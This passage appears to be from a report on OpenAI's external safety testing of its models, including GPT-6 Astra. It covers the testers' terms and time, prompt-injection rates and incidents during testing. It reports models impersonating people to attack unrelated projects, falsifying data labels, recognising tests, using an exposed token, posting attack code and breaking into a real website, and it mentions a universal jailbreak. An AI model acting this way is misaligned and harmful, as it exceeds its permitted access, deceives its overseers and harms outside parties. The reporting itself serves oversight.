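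OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment, and OpenAI's statement does not include the rates. Separating pay from results removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but assessors who hope for another contract still have a reason to do so.

OpenAI checks assessors' publications for accuracy as well as for confidential information. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after this check, so assessors have a realistic chance of approval. But readers can't tell from the reports what changes, if any, OpenAI asked for, and the accuracy check gives OpenAI a lot of room to dispute criticism of itself.

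### Specialist organisations and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. This means it can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Several of the outside results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from organisations with their own test systems.

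Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. OpenAI published no such score for GPT-4. A fixed set of challenges lets a firm measure the change from one model to the next.

Gray Swan, a company that runs automated attacks on AI systems, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could take control of Astra. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27% for Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test of the same weakness, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed would be about 3%. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures don't conflict, but they show why a company shouldn't rely only on attacks it has written itself.

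UK AISI studied what Astra would do during a difficult hacking exercise when it seemed to have internet access by accident. Everything outside the exercise was simulated. The model sometimes attacked software projects unrelated to the task, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute didn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

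The institute also tests safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's red teamers found a universal attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI called this work a preliminary step into a new kind of red teaming.

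### How long the testers had

Apollo Research had three days with Astra, but only two days when it could run large numbers of tests while reading the model's reasoning. The table compares this with earlier work.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 cohort | About six months, with 10 to 40 hours for each tester, according to Murgia |
| GPT-4o red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 |
| Seven biology experts on ChatGPT Agent | 3 to 5 hours each |
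| FAR.AI on ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours over two weeks |
| Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | Three days |

These were different jobs, so the table doesn't prove that OpenAI has shortened its testing as a whole. Automation also lets an organisation do more in a day. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. No group of human testers could have read 10,000 conversations in three days.

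An automated test can only measure what somebody has already thought of. White, for example, had been testing GPT-4 for months before he gave it chemistry tools.

At the highest setting, Astra's reasoning showed signs in about half the samples that the model knew it was being tested. Because of this and the limited time, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it would behave as its makers intended. OpenAI printed this judgment in the card and released the model anyway, citing other evidence, including its own tests, that Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol.

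### Accidents during outside tests

Outside testing can create risks of its own. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by UK AISI and Irregular.

UK AISI had switched off the programs that block hacking requests and allowed internet access, so that the models could work like real attackers. It told them which simulated networks to attack but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Sol used another company's access token, which a different AI system had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside services. It also put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the tests began and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI says there is no evidence that the attack code reached anyone.

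Someone at Irregular had misconfigured the test environment. The models were told they were offline, but they weren't. A target's invented name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. The model also found and used login details for the site.

In the published chemistry test of GPT-4, the worst practical outcome was a parcel delivered to a home address. Testing a model like Sol requires isolated computers and people to monitor them, which individual experts can't arrange at home. This is a strong reason to give such work to organisations, although organisations made the mistakes in these two cases. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it permits internet access and what should make a tester stop.

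### Where individual experts still fit in

By 2026, specialist organisations and government institutes were doing much of the published outside testing of OpenAI's models for hacking, deception and sabotage. Individual experts still assessed biological dangers and attacked safeguards, at least in the ChatGPT Agent campaign. OpenAI also tested Astra on requests taken from "adversarial human red-teaming", though it is unclear how many came from outsiders. In September 2026, OpenAI pledged to place evaluators inside the company, where they could follow a model during development. It isn't yet clear which tests they will take over, and researchers have already complained about the limits on their access.

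In July 2025, OpenAI credited the 16 Network members who tested ChatGPT Agent. Four months later, OpenAI mentioned "structured red teaming efforts" in its statement on external testing but did not name the Network. Its page for the Network still shows applications as closed.

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited outside researchers to propose evaluations of the company's next models or demonstrations of their dangers. The Network's call had not offered its members this opportunity. Applications for early access closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI also runs a bounty programme for safety flaws, which pays for faults that lead directly to harm and that the company can fix in a definite way. The programme excludes tricks that only make a model rude.

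These routes suit people who can build a test or break a safeguard, but are a poor fit for Boru Gollo or Roya Pakzad, neither of whom had found an isolated flaw that an engineer could fix quickly.
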